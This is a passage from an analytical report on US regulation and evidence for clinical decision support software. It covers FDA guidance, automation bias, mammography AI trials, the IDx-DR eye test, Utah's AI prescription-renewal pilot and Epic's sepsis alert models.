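In January 2026 the FDA moved urgency to the fourth criterion, where it now discusses automation bias as well. It also introduced "enforcement discretion" for some software that gives a single answer. The FDA still thinks such software fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This protects developers less than the exemption does, because the product is still legally a device and the FDA could change its policy without a new law.

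In its new guidance, the FDA links automation bias to urgency, reasoning that clinicians in a hurry can't adequately consider other information. That is plausible, but having time does not remove the bias. The physicians in the Pakistani trial were not making urgent decisions, and those who received flawed advice still scored lower. In the mammography experiment, a single wrong grade misled most of the inexperienced radiologists. That experiment did not test a list of possible grades, so it can't show whether the FDA was right in 2022 to worry more about single answers.

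The condition that "only one option is clinically appropriate" is also unclear. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use, but doctors choosing an antibiotic often have several reasonable options. The agency seemed to apply a looser test at a public meeting for industry in March 2026. In the FDA's transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official, Aneesh Deoras, was asked about software that produces one risk score. He said that enforcement discretion applies where providing a single score is clinically appropriate. That test concerns how to present a result, and it is much easier to meet than showing that a patient has only one suitable treatment.

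### Cardiovascular risk in the long term and in the next 24 hours

A pair of examples in the guidance shows where the line falls. The first is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The second does the same thing but predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the slides for the March meeting, set out which criteria each version fails:

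| Criterion | Long-term risk | Risk in the next 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met | Met |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. Options, with no single specific output | Not met | Not met |
| 4. Independent review of the basis | Met | Not met |
| Outcome | FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA regulates it as a device |

Both versions pass the first criterion because a blood pressure reading and a laboratory result are single measurements. They fail the third because each gives one specific output. Enforcement discretion still covers the long-term version, since a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a preventive drug has time to look at the inputs and the evidence. It can't cover the 24-hour version, which also fails the fourth criterion. The FDA would treat the two versions differently even if they were equally accurate and came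 with identical explanations, because of how soon the clinician must act.

The FDA does not give a time limit. Deoras said at the meeting that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail the fourth criterion, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. But an alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device because it supports an urgent decision.

It is reasonable to regulate software based on urgency, but advice that isn't urgent can also be dangerous. If a long-term risk score wrongly rates a patient as low risk, the patient may go without a preventive drug for years before anyone has reason to question the score.

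### No required catch rate

The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to enable, and it does not require evidence that clinicians reject wrong advice when they review it. The guidance comes closest to requiring such evidence where it states that, in some cases, "developers may need to perform usability testing". Usability testing means observing intended users as they do realistic tasks, and it could include wrong recommendations to see which users notice them.

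At the March meeting, someone asked what usability evidence developers should keep and whether there was a standard for showing adequate independent review. Deoras replied that the FDA had no specific recommendations. The agency may ask for information on usability testing if it doubts that a product meets the fourth criterion. Developers therefore don't have to measure how often clinicians catch the software's errors, or meet a minimum rate.

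A developer who follows the guidance will disclose something about *e* in the error formula through its validation results, but need not disclose anything about *c* or *w*, which depend on the clinician.

In the CORA experiment, physicians could read the passages that CORA cited, which is much of what the FDA wants a clinician to see, but they still missed most of its errors. CORA was a research system answering exam questions, so the result does not prove that clinicians would do as badly with an exempt product.

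Under the U.S. Code, the health secretary, whose department includes the FDA, can bring an exempt software function back under device law after finding that its use would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The secretary must publish a proposed order with the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. One factor in the decision is whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for the advice, so here too the criterion is the opportunity for review and not its results.

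This power reverses the usual burden of proof, because the government has to show that an exempt product is likely to be harmful instead of the developer having to show that it is safe. That will probably be difficult, because device reporting rules don't cover software that is not a device, and the harm from a doctor following a wrong recommendation may look like an ordinary clinical mistake.

### Language models and the basis for an answer

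Simple decision support software can usually show exactly why it made a recommendation. A drug-interaction checker, for instance, finds two interacting drugs in the patient's record and shows the warning from the label, so the clinician sees the rule the software applied.

A language model can also give reasons, but it generates them as text, just as it generates its answer, so they may be medically sound without being what produced the answer. Suppose a doctor types notes about a breathless patient and mentions that she suspects pneumonia. The model suggests pneumonia and points to the fever and cough. The doctor confirms that the patient has both and accepts the suggestion. But her own suspicion may have led the model to suggest pneumonia, and without it the model might have ranked a blood clot in the lung first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* makes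 this a realistic worry, because it found that clinician input moved models' lists of diagnoses much closer to the clinician's.

Whether such a model can meet the fourth criterion depends on what "basis" means. It could mean the evidence that justifies a recommendation, such as the patient's test results and a guideline. A clinician can check that evidence regardless of how the model reached its answer, much as a doctor can judge a colleague's argument without knowing how the colleague thought of it. On this reading, a language model with accurate citations could qualify.

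The basis of a recommendation could also mean whatever produced it. The FDA seems to want clinicians to see at least some of this. It says that understanding how the software's logic was applied to the patient will help clinicians, and it faults the mammogram software for not revealing the key variables. A language model's list of reasons is weak evidence of which variables affected its recommendation. A developer could get better evidence by changing a fact that the model cites and checking whether the recommendation changes, but the guidance does not specifically call for this.

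When asked in March, Deoras said that a language model may meet the criterion if it "can sufficiently enable" independent review. He did not say which meaning of "basis" applies or how a developer could show that the review is sufficient. A developer could therefore meet the recommendations on paper by displaying fluent reasons and real citations, while the clinician has little idea what determined the answer.

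The exemption depends largely on a product's stated purpose, which is a further problem for general chatbots because clinicians may use them for something else. A developer can state that its chatbot is not for urgent decisions, but a doctor can ask it about an emergency as easily as about long-term care.

### Arguments for and against the exemption

The best argument for the exemption is that useful software reaches patients sooner. Even if clinicians review its advice imperfectly, patients can be better off than with no software at all. The physicians in the CORA experiment did better with the system than on their own, so a long wait for similar systems would also have a downside. Exempt software also includes simple tools such as reminders for cancer screening and warnings about drug allergies. Requiring a trial for each one would take money and time away from riskier products.

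Developers also have to update released software when the drug labels and guidelines it relies on change, and waiting for a regulator could leave clinicians with outdated advice.

Doctors already use textbooks, journals and advice from colleagues without the FDA approving each source, and they are trained and licensed to judge which sources to trust. Software that finds the right page of a guideline is arguably more like a textbook than like a medical device such as a pacemaker.

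This argument is convincing when the clinician can see the rule and apply it. It is much less convincing for a language model or a statistical model that combines dozens of variables, because the clinician can't work through the calculation and may have to take the result largely on trust. Unlike a textbook, the software also uses the patient's record to produce a confident answer about that patient.

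The main objection to the exemption is that it treats the opportunity to review advice as effective review. Toro-Tobon's point about clinicians with full workloads applies here. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces harm, and a developer can meet all four criteria without any evidence that oversight does so. The FDA could keep the exemption but ask developers of more complex software for a small test of whether clinicians catch wrong recommendations mixed in with correct ones. It would not have to review every reminder and allergy warning. The Pakistani trial needed only 44 physicians to detect a large effect, although measuring a catch rate precisely would take more.

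A test like that would add costs, and a developer might get a good result by choosing errors that are easy to spot. Still, it would check the exemption's central assumption, which disclosure alone cannot do.

### FDA action since January 2026

The FDA has mostly moved towards lighter regulation. The agency said its January 6 guidance was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", though Danzis and Dworkin found the changes more measured than some people had expected (*What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, 2026). The next day, the FDA withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

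MedTech Dive reported in September on a pilot called TEMPO that lets companies collect data from real-world use while exempt from authorisation before sale. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice. Decision support covered by the software exemption needs no authorisation either, but device law does not require its developers to collect such data.

In August the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper outlines a possible way to rate a device's risk by combining its clinical significance with its autonomy, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. The discussion paper also suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors, first with benchmark tests and then with clinical confirmation. RAPS's *FDA seeks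 feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA's account of two recent studies that concluded generative AI is too "broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device regulation to evaluate effectively.

The proposal is still at an early stage, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring. The agency received a lot of conflicting advice before comments closed on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 submissions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also asks the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device.

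If the FDA agrees, the new assessments will not apply to exempt language models. A model that interprets a scan might have to pass an examination like the ones doctors take before a hospital could buy it, but a model that reads the radiologist's written report and suggests what to do next could avoid that examination if its developer meets the four criteria.

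## US device clearance with and without a clinician reading the output

Decision support that falls outside the exemption is a medical device, and its developer usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it. The evidence the agency wants depends on the risk, whether a similar product is already on the market, and what the clinician is supposed to do with the output.

### Clearance by comparison with an earlier product

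Most AI devices reach the US market by the 510(k) route. The developer must show that the new product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. In its draft guidance on what developers should submit, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA confirms that the predicate doesn't have to contain AI.

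A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can take the De Novo route. The FDA judges the device directly and can set conditions for later products of the same type. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the developer must provide direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

The draft guidance includes a fictional 510(k) summary to show how the comparison works. The software in the example analyses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of "Disease X", defined as a thickened heart wall. Its sensitivity is 87%, compared with 82% for the predicate, and its specificity is 83%, compared with 81%. In the example, the developer validated the software on past records of 25,000 patients at five American health systems.

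The example's positive predictive value is 56%, but it would drop to about 9% in a clinic where only 2% of the people screened had the disease. Doctors are meant to combine the result with their own judgement, but a study of old records can't show how they would react when about ten of every eleven positive results are false.

### The 2025 draft and the human-AI team

The FDA issued the draft guidance in January 2025 and still marks it "not for implementation". The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its second-tier list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it to the top tier in October 2026 and aims to finish it within 12 months. Even the final version will contain only recommendations, which developers need not follow.

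In the draft, the FDA distinguishes two kinds of performance testing. Standalone testing compares the device's output with the correct answer. Testing of the "human-AI team" shows whether the intended user does at least as well with the device as alone or with another device. The agency wants more emphasis on the team when a person interprets the output and makes the decision. Some devices may need both kinds of evidence.

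The FDA is also more open in the draft than in its rules for exempt software about how hard it is to review AI advice. It warns that users of complex neural networks "may not be able to easily and independently verify" a recommendation, even with full information about the model. It adds that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it, and that a poorly designed explanation can significantly mislead them. But a developer of exempt software can largely satisfy the FDA through disclosure.

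The FDA treats the user interface, including screens, alarms, labelling and training, as part of the device's safety. It recommends that developers show what information users get, when and in what form. If a developer relies on a warning message to prevent a mistake, the agency wants an analysis of whether the message works.

Usability testing is the usual way to find out how users interpret and act on a device's output. The FDA expects formal testing, called human factors validation, when a device involves a critical task, which is one that could cause serious harm if someone does it wrongly or not at all. For other devices, developers may choose to test usability to support a claim that they have controlled a risk. The FDA's draft guidance suggests that developers of more complex devices could run a small clinical study that records how users interpreted the output and what they then did.

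A study could measure how often clinicians catch a device's wrong outputs, but ordinary usability tests are too small to do this precisely. The FDA's guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each user group. If 10 of 15 doctors reject a wrong output, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 38% to 88%. A test of that size can reveal a badly placed warning, but it is far too small to show whether clinician review removes more errors than it adds.

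### How a reader study works

The main evidence for software that helps clinicians interpret medical images is typically a reader study. For example, a developer testing software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms might collect 240 old mammograms, 100 of them from women with cancer. The reference standard, which is the best available evidence of whether each woman had cancer, might be a biopsy for the women with cancer and a clear follow-up examination for the others.

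Sixteen radiologists then read every mammogram twice, once with the software and once without. Half start with the software, and several weeks pass between the two readings so that nobody remembers the cases. Each time, the radiologists score how suspicious the image looks without knowing which women had cancer.

The usual summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case, with ties counting as half:

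AUC = P(cancer score > healthy score) + ½ P(equal scores)

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The developer averages the difference between the two conditions across readers and calculates a confidence interval that allows for variation in both readers and cases, because a gain that holds only for these 16 radiologists or 240 images would be of little use. The FDA wants the developer to fix the success criterion in advance, and it generally rejects a main result that ignores statistical uncertainty.

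This is a fair test of whether the software can help a radiologist who is concentrating on it. Screening is different, mainly because cancer is rare. Suppose the software marks 90% of mammograms with cancer and 20% of those without:

| | Reader study | Routine screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 240 | 10,000 |
| Women with cancer | 100 | 50 |
| Marked, with cancer | 90 | 45 |
| Marked, without cancer | 28 | 1,990 |
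| Share of marked mammograms with cancer | 76% | 2% |

The software is identical in both columns. In the study, a radiologist soon learns that a mark usually means cancer. After a few months of screening, she has learned that a mark almost never means cancer, and she may start to dismiss marks quickly, or recall many healthy women for further tests because she doesn't dare to ignore them. The number of cancers does not mathematically affect the AUC, but it can change how the radiologist responds to the marks.

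The study also leaves out the queue of unread images, the interruptions and the way users slowly come to trust a system that is usually right. Monitoring after sale could detect some of these effects. The draft lists changes in users' behaviour as something a developer might monitor, but the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device.

Reader studies contain the data needed to calculate a catch rate, because the developer knows both the right answer and what the software marked. The draft's recommendations cover overall performance and patient subgroups but do not single out cases where the device is wrong. An average gain in AUC can therefore hide a catch rate as poor as that of the dermatology physicians using CORA. Reporting results separately for cases where the device is right and cases where it is wrong would take a developer almost no extra work.

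Many authorised devices have no public evidence from users. Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated*, reviewed 130 devices and found that 126 had only retrospective studies. Most of the studies did not compare clinicians' performance with and without the AI. Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed 903 devices and found reports of clinical performance studies for 505, of which 41 were prospective and 12 randomised. The larger audit does not count devices with evidence from users, because it sorts studies by design and a prospective study can still test the software alone. Both audits relied on public documents, and developers may have given the FDA evidence that those documents omit.

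### Computer-aided detection in American mammography

Breast screening shows that a device with promising test results can run into problems in routine use. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammography in 1998, based on evidence from stored mammograms and radiologists' readings of them. The software marked suspicious areas, and the radiologist was supposed to read the image before checking the marks. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, paid extra for its use, and most US screening centres eventually adopted it.

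Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection software during the study. At those seven centres, the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, and biopsies rose by a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could easily explain that increase.

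*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009, when the technology was well established. The study addressed two possible objections to the earlier findings, that radiologists were still getting used to the software and that the images were on film. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 in both groups. Specificity was also about the same, so the software no longer added false alarms, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore most of its marks.

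More worryingly, among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was lower with it. This is consistent with omission errors, in which radiologists take an unmarked image as reassurance. But it is weak evidence for that explanation, because the mammograms were not randomly assigned and the centres with the software may have differed in other ways.

Neither study proves that the original reader evidence was wrong. Radiologists in a test may have found more cancers when they considered every mark carefully. The mistake was to assume that they would be as careful through thousands of normal mammograms.

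### The Swedish MASAI trial

Modern software is much more accurate, and Swedish researchers tested it while avoiding most of these problems. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomised more than 105,000 women in the national screening programme between 2021 and 2022. Radiologists read the images as part of their normal work for well over a year, and cancers were as common as usual.

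In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software Transpara first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how one radiologist then read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

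This design accounts for nearly all of the saved work. About a tenth of examinations get the top score, so 100 examinations need 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction. The trial's actual reduction was 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That figure is for readings, not hours, and some of the remaining readings may take longer.

The researchers first analysed results from 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and that the researchers treated it as evidence that detection had not declined. False positives were 1.5% in both groups. The difference in detection became clear once all the women had been screened. Gommers and colleagues (2026) then reported the rate of interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, in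 *The Lancet*. Doctors diagnose these cancers between a clear screening result and the next appointment, so they include cancers that the radiologists missed.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI was not more than 20% worse. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although a reduction is more likely than an increase.

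Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers therefore would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would probably have been found at that screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but harmless cancers also tend to be small and contained. Results from the next screening round should help to distinguish earlier detection of harmful cancers from detection of harmless ones.

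MASAI is still far better evidence of safe use than a reader study. Its results reflect how radiologists actually used the software, including any tendency to read less carefully when they saw a low score. It doesn't measure how often radiologists catch the software's errors, but a hospital needs that figure less if it knows how many cancers the radiologists and software together find and miss.

The findings are harder to apply in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop. The trial did not compare one radiologist using AI with one working without it. Software updates also make the findings harder to apply, because MASAI tested only version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions* reports that, in Norwegian screening data, version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, compared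 with 93.5% for version 2.1. Under the trial's rules, one radiologist alone would have read about 13% of those cancers with the old version and 6.5% with the new one. The update looks like an improvement, but it changes which women get a second reader.

### An eye test that no clinician reads

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous test for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it recommends retaking them or referring the patient. No clinician interprets the images before the patient gets the result.

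IDx-DR had no predicate, so it took the De Novo route. Its main evidence was a prospective trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, reported in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff et al., 2018). Existing staff with no experience of eye photography operated the system after four hours of training. An independent reading centre determined the correct diagnoses from more detailed images that the software did not have.

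Among the 819 patients in the analysis, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. However, the confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the true value could be below the target. About one in eight patients with the disease would get a negative result, and nobody would look at their photographs again for a year.

When no clinician reviews the output, the catch rate and the wrong override rate are both zero, so the final error rate equals the model's error rate. A standalone trial in the intended clinics, with the intended staff operating the camera, therefore comes close to testing the diagnosis as patients will receive it. A standalone trial of software that advises a radiologist would not measure the radiologist's effect on the final diagnosis.

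Comparing the software's accuracy with a specialist's leaves out what happens after the result. A correct referral does not help a patient who never sees the specialist. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Increases Screening and Follow-Up for Diabetic Retinopathy in Youth* (Wolf and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes. All of those offered an autonomous test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way had their eyes examined, which is a large practical benefit for the autonomous test.

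### Utah's prescription renewal pilot

Utah is trying to remove the clinician from a different kind of decision, the renewal of prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. On January 6, 2026, the state announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews these prescriptions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in such decisions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

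The agreement lasts 12 months and phases out physician review. Physicians review the software's output for the first 250 patients, and some cases escalate automatically to a person. The agreement is meant to help patients who run out of medicine because they can't get or afford an appointment. A patient who stops taking a blood pressure drug may be in more danger than one who gets a slightly imperfect renewal.

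A review of 250 patients can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. The sample also gives little information about each of the 192 drugs.

At the launch, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports lower agreement over the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So for every 100 requests, the software recommended six or seven renewals that the reviewing physician would not have approved.

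Some of these disagreements may be harmless, since a physician might only want a recent blood test first. But these are the cases whose outcomes will change once renewals no longer require prior review. The 91% may also be too high, because the reviewers work for the company and saw the software's recommendation before judging each case, which can produce automation bias. The state has begun an independent review, which would be most informative if its physicians decided each case before seeing the software's recommendation.

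The strongest objection came from the state's own medical regulator, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which complained in April that nobody had consulted it and urged the state to suspend the programme immediately. It argued that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. Agreement figures are weak evidence against this objection, because a renewal may look reasonable to a physician who reviews the request even when an appointment would have revealed that the patient needed a different drug.

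Much depends on what information the software has about the patient. In May, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to the patient's existing health record for the pilot. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the benefits of this access against the information American clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is sensible because many doctors also renew prescriptions without a complete record. But a doctor can call another clinic when something seems odd, and the state would need to test whether the software can detect the same cases.

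The pilot continued despite the board's letter, and physicians were still reviewing the renewals when Fierce Healthcare described the five-month results. All the evidence so far therefore comes from the supervised stage, not from the arrangement the pilot was set up to test.

### Whether removing the clinician raises the standard of evidence

The FDA authorised IDx-DR, the autonomous eye test, on better evidence than it had for the first mammography software, which was supported by readings of old images. IDx-DR had a prospective trial in the clinics where staff would use it, with targets set in advance. It seems reasonable to require stronger evidence for a device when nobody will check its output, and the draft guidance similarly matches the type of study to the device's role.

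An aid to clinicians may need a more demanding study than a device that works without one. A trial of 900 people could test nearly everything about how the eye test reaches its result. The MASAI trial needed more than 105,000 women and two years of follow-up to find out whether radiologists and the Transpara software screen safely together. No regulator had made that trial a condition of sale, and Transpara was already on the market when it began. Regulators have tended to accept less evidence when a clinician is involved in the decision, even though the clinician makes the result harder to predict.

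Removing the clinician does not automatically bring stricter requirements either. Utah accepted the prescription software without a trial like the eye test's and is collecting evidence while patients use it. State and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The federal exemption for reviewable decision support would be a poor fit for this software, because the exemption depends on a health professional being able to review the advice.

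Utah's approach has some merit, because renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen is usually less risky than making a diagnosis, and supervised use provides information that a laboratory test can't. But before the first patient used the software, the state could have asked Doctronic to run it on several thousand past requests, including some that should clearly be refused, such as one for a drug that interacts dangerously with a new prescription. Independent physicians could then have counted how many of those it approved.

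The FDA may eventually tie its requirements more closely to autonomy, one of the two factors in its August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency states that the paper does not set expectations for the evidence developers must submit, but it plans to draft guidance on generative AI-enabled devices in fiscal 2027.

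## Sepsis alerts in hospital records and the US transparency rule

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for it because early treatment saves lives. Many American hospitals screen using software in their electronic health records that alerts doctors and nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis.

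The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health records company Epic Systems released in 2018. It gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score above the hospital's threshold triggers an alert. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version, and that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

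### The Michigan evaluation

The first version did poorly in a large test at the University of Michigan, which Wong, Otles and colleagues published in 2021. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises the results for 38,455 hospitalisations. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. Its sensitivity was 33%, its specificity 83% and its positive predictive value 12%. The counts behind these figures show what they would mean on a ward:

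| | Hospitalisations |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| Flagged by the model | 6,971 |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 843 |
| Flagged, with sepsis and no timely antibiotics | 183 |

The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Sepsis was present in 843 of those flagged, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors gave 660 of the 843 timely antibiotics, so the alert was of little use for those 660 unless it prompted the treatment.

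That leaves 183 patients for whom the alert offered a clear chance to improve care, or one for every 38 flagged (6,971 ÷ 183). This ratio favours the model because it counts each hospitalisation once, however often the alert fired, and assumes that the alert came early enough to help.

Epic disputed the findings, arguing that the researchers had left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Adjusting the threshold does matter, but it mostly trades missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse, and it doesn't change the AUC.

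The first version's results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The poor results may be partly because the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so her suspicion can raise the score, which then appears to confirm it.

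*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures seem to be AUCs written as percentages, so 53% is barely better than guessing.

Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to the same article. A rate this low could reflect good judgment as well as staff error or alert fatigue. If only 12% of alerts were correct, as at Michigan, staff who responded to every correct alert and no others would respond to 12% of all alerts. Like an override rate, the acknowledgement rate doesn't show whether staff responded to the right alerts.

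### Epic's second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a locally trained model. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Epic said that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

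Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. To compare them fairly, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The ranges below run from the worst site to the best:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |
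| Flagged patients per sepsis case | 14 to 7 | 8 to 4 |

The second version is a real improvement. It still performed well when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. For the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign, depending on the site.

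The last row of the table understates the workload because it credits the model if any score before the sepsis crosses the threshold, even days earlier. A nurse who receives an alert needs to know whether the patient is likely to develop sepsis soon. If only sepsis that begins within 12 hours counts, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case, so a vendor could truthfully quote either four or 35 for the same model. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the total in a simulation, but it did not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

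The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also differed between sites, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. This is a strong argument for validating the model locally, even if Epic has already tested it elsewhere.

At Michigan, the model could not give a reliable score to 30% of sepsis patients, because they met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients from the accuracy figures. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity from 60% to about 42% (0.70 × 0.60). These patients are already very ill when they arrive, so doctors may recognise many of them without an alert.

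The alerts were also live during the study, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. The definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted both could help a patient meet the definition and then be counted as correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level, which makes a large effect unlikely. The study was not designed to measure whether the alerts saved lives.

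### TREWS and the effect of a prompt response

There is some evidence on whether the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, affects patient deaths. Nurses and intensive care doctors helped design it, and clinicians confirm an alert when they agree with it. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied its use at five hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the study covered more than 590,000 patient encounters and that the mortality analysis included 6,877 encounters involving sepsis.

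After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7%. If the alert caused the whole reduction, TREWS would be one of the more valuable pieces of software in a hospital.

However, every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the result concerns prompt responses to alerts. It doesn't measure the effect of installing TREWS, which a hospital without the software would need to know. Some doctors who confirmed an alert quickly would have treated the patient just as quickly without one.

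The comparison was also not randomised. Clinicians probably confirm an alert fastest when the patient has an obvious infection and rapidly falling blood pressure, and these patients may also get the right treatment sooner. On a short-staffed ward, both the confirmation and the antibiotics may come late. These patterns could produce a gap in mortality even if the alert had no effect.

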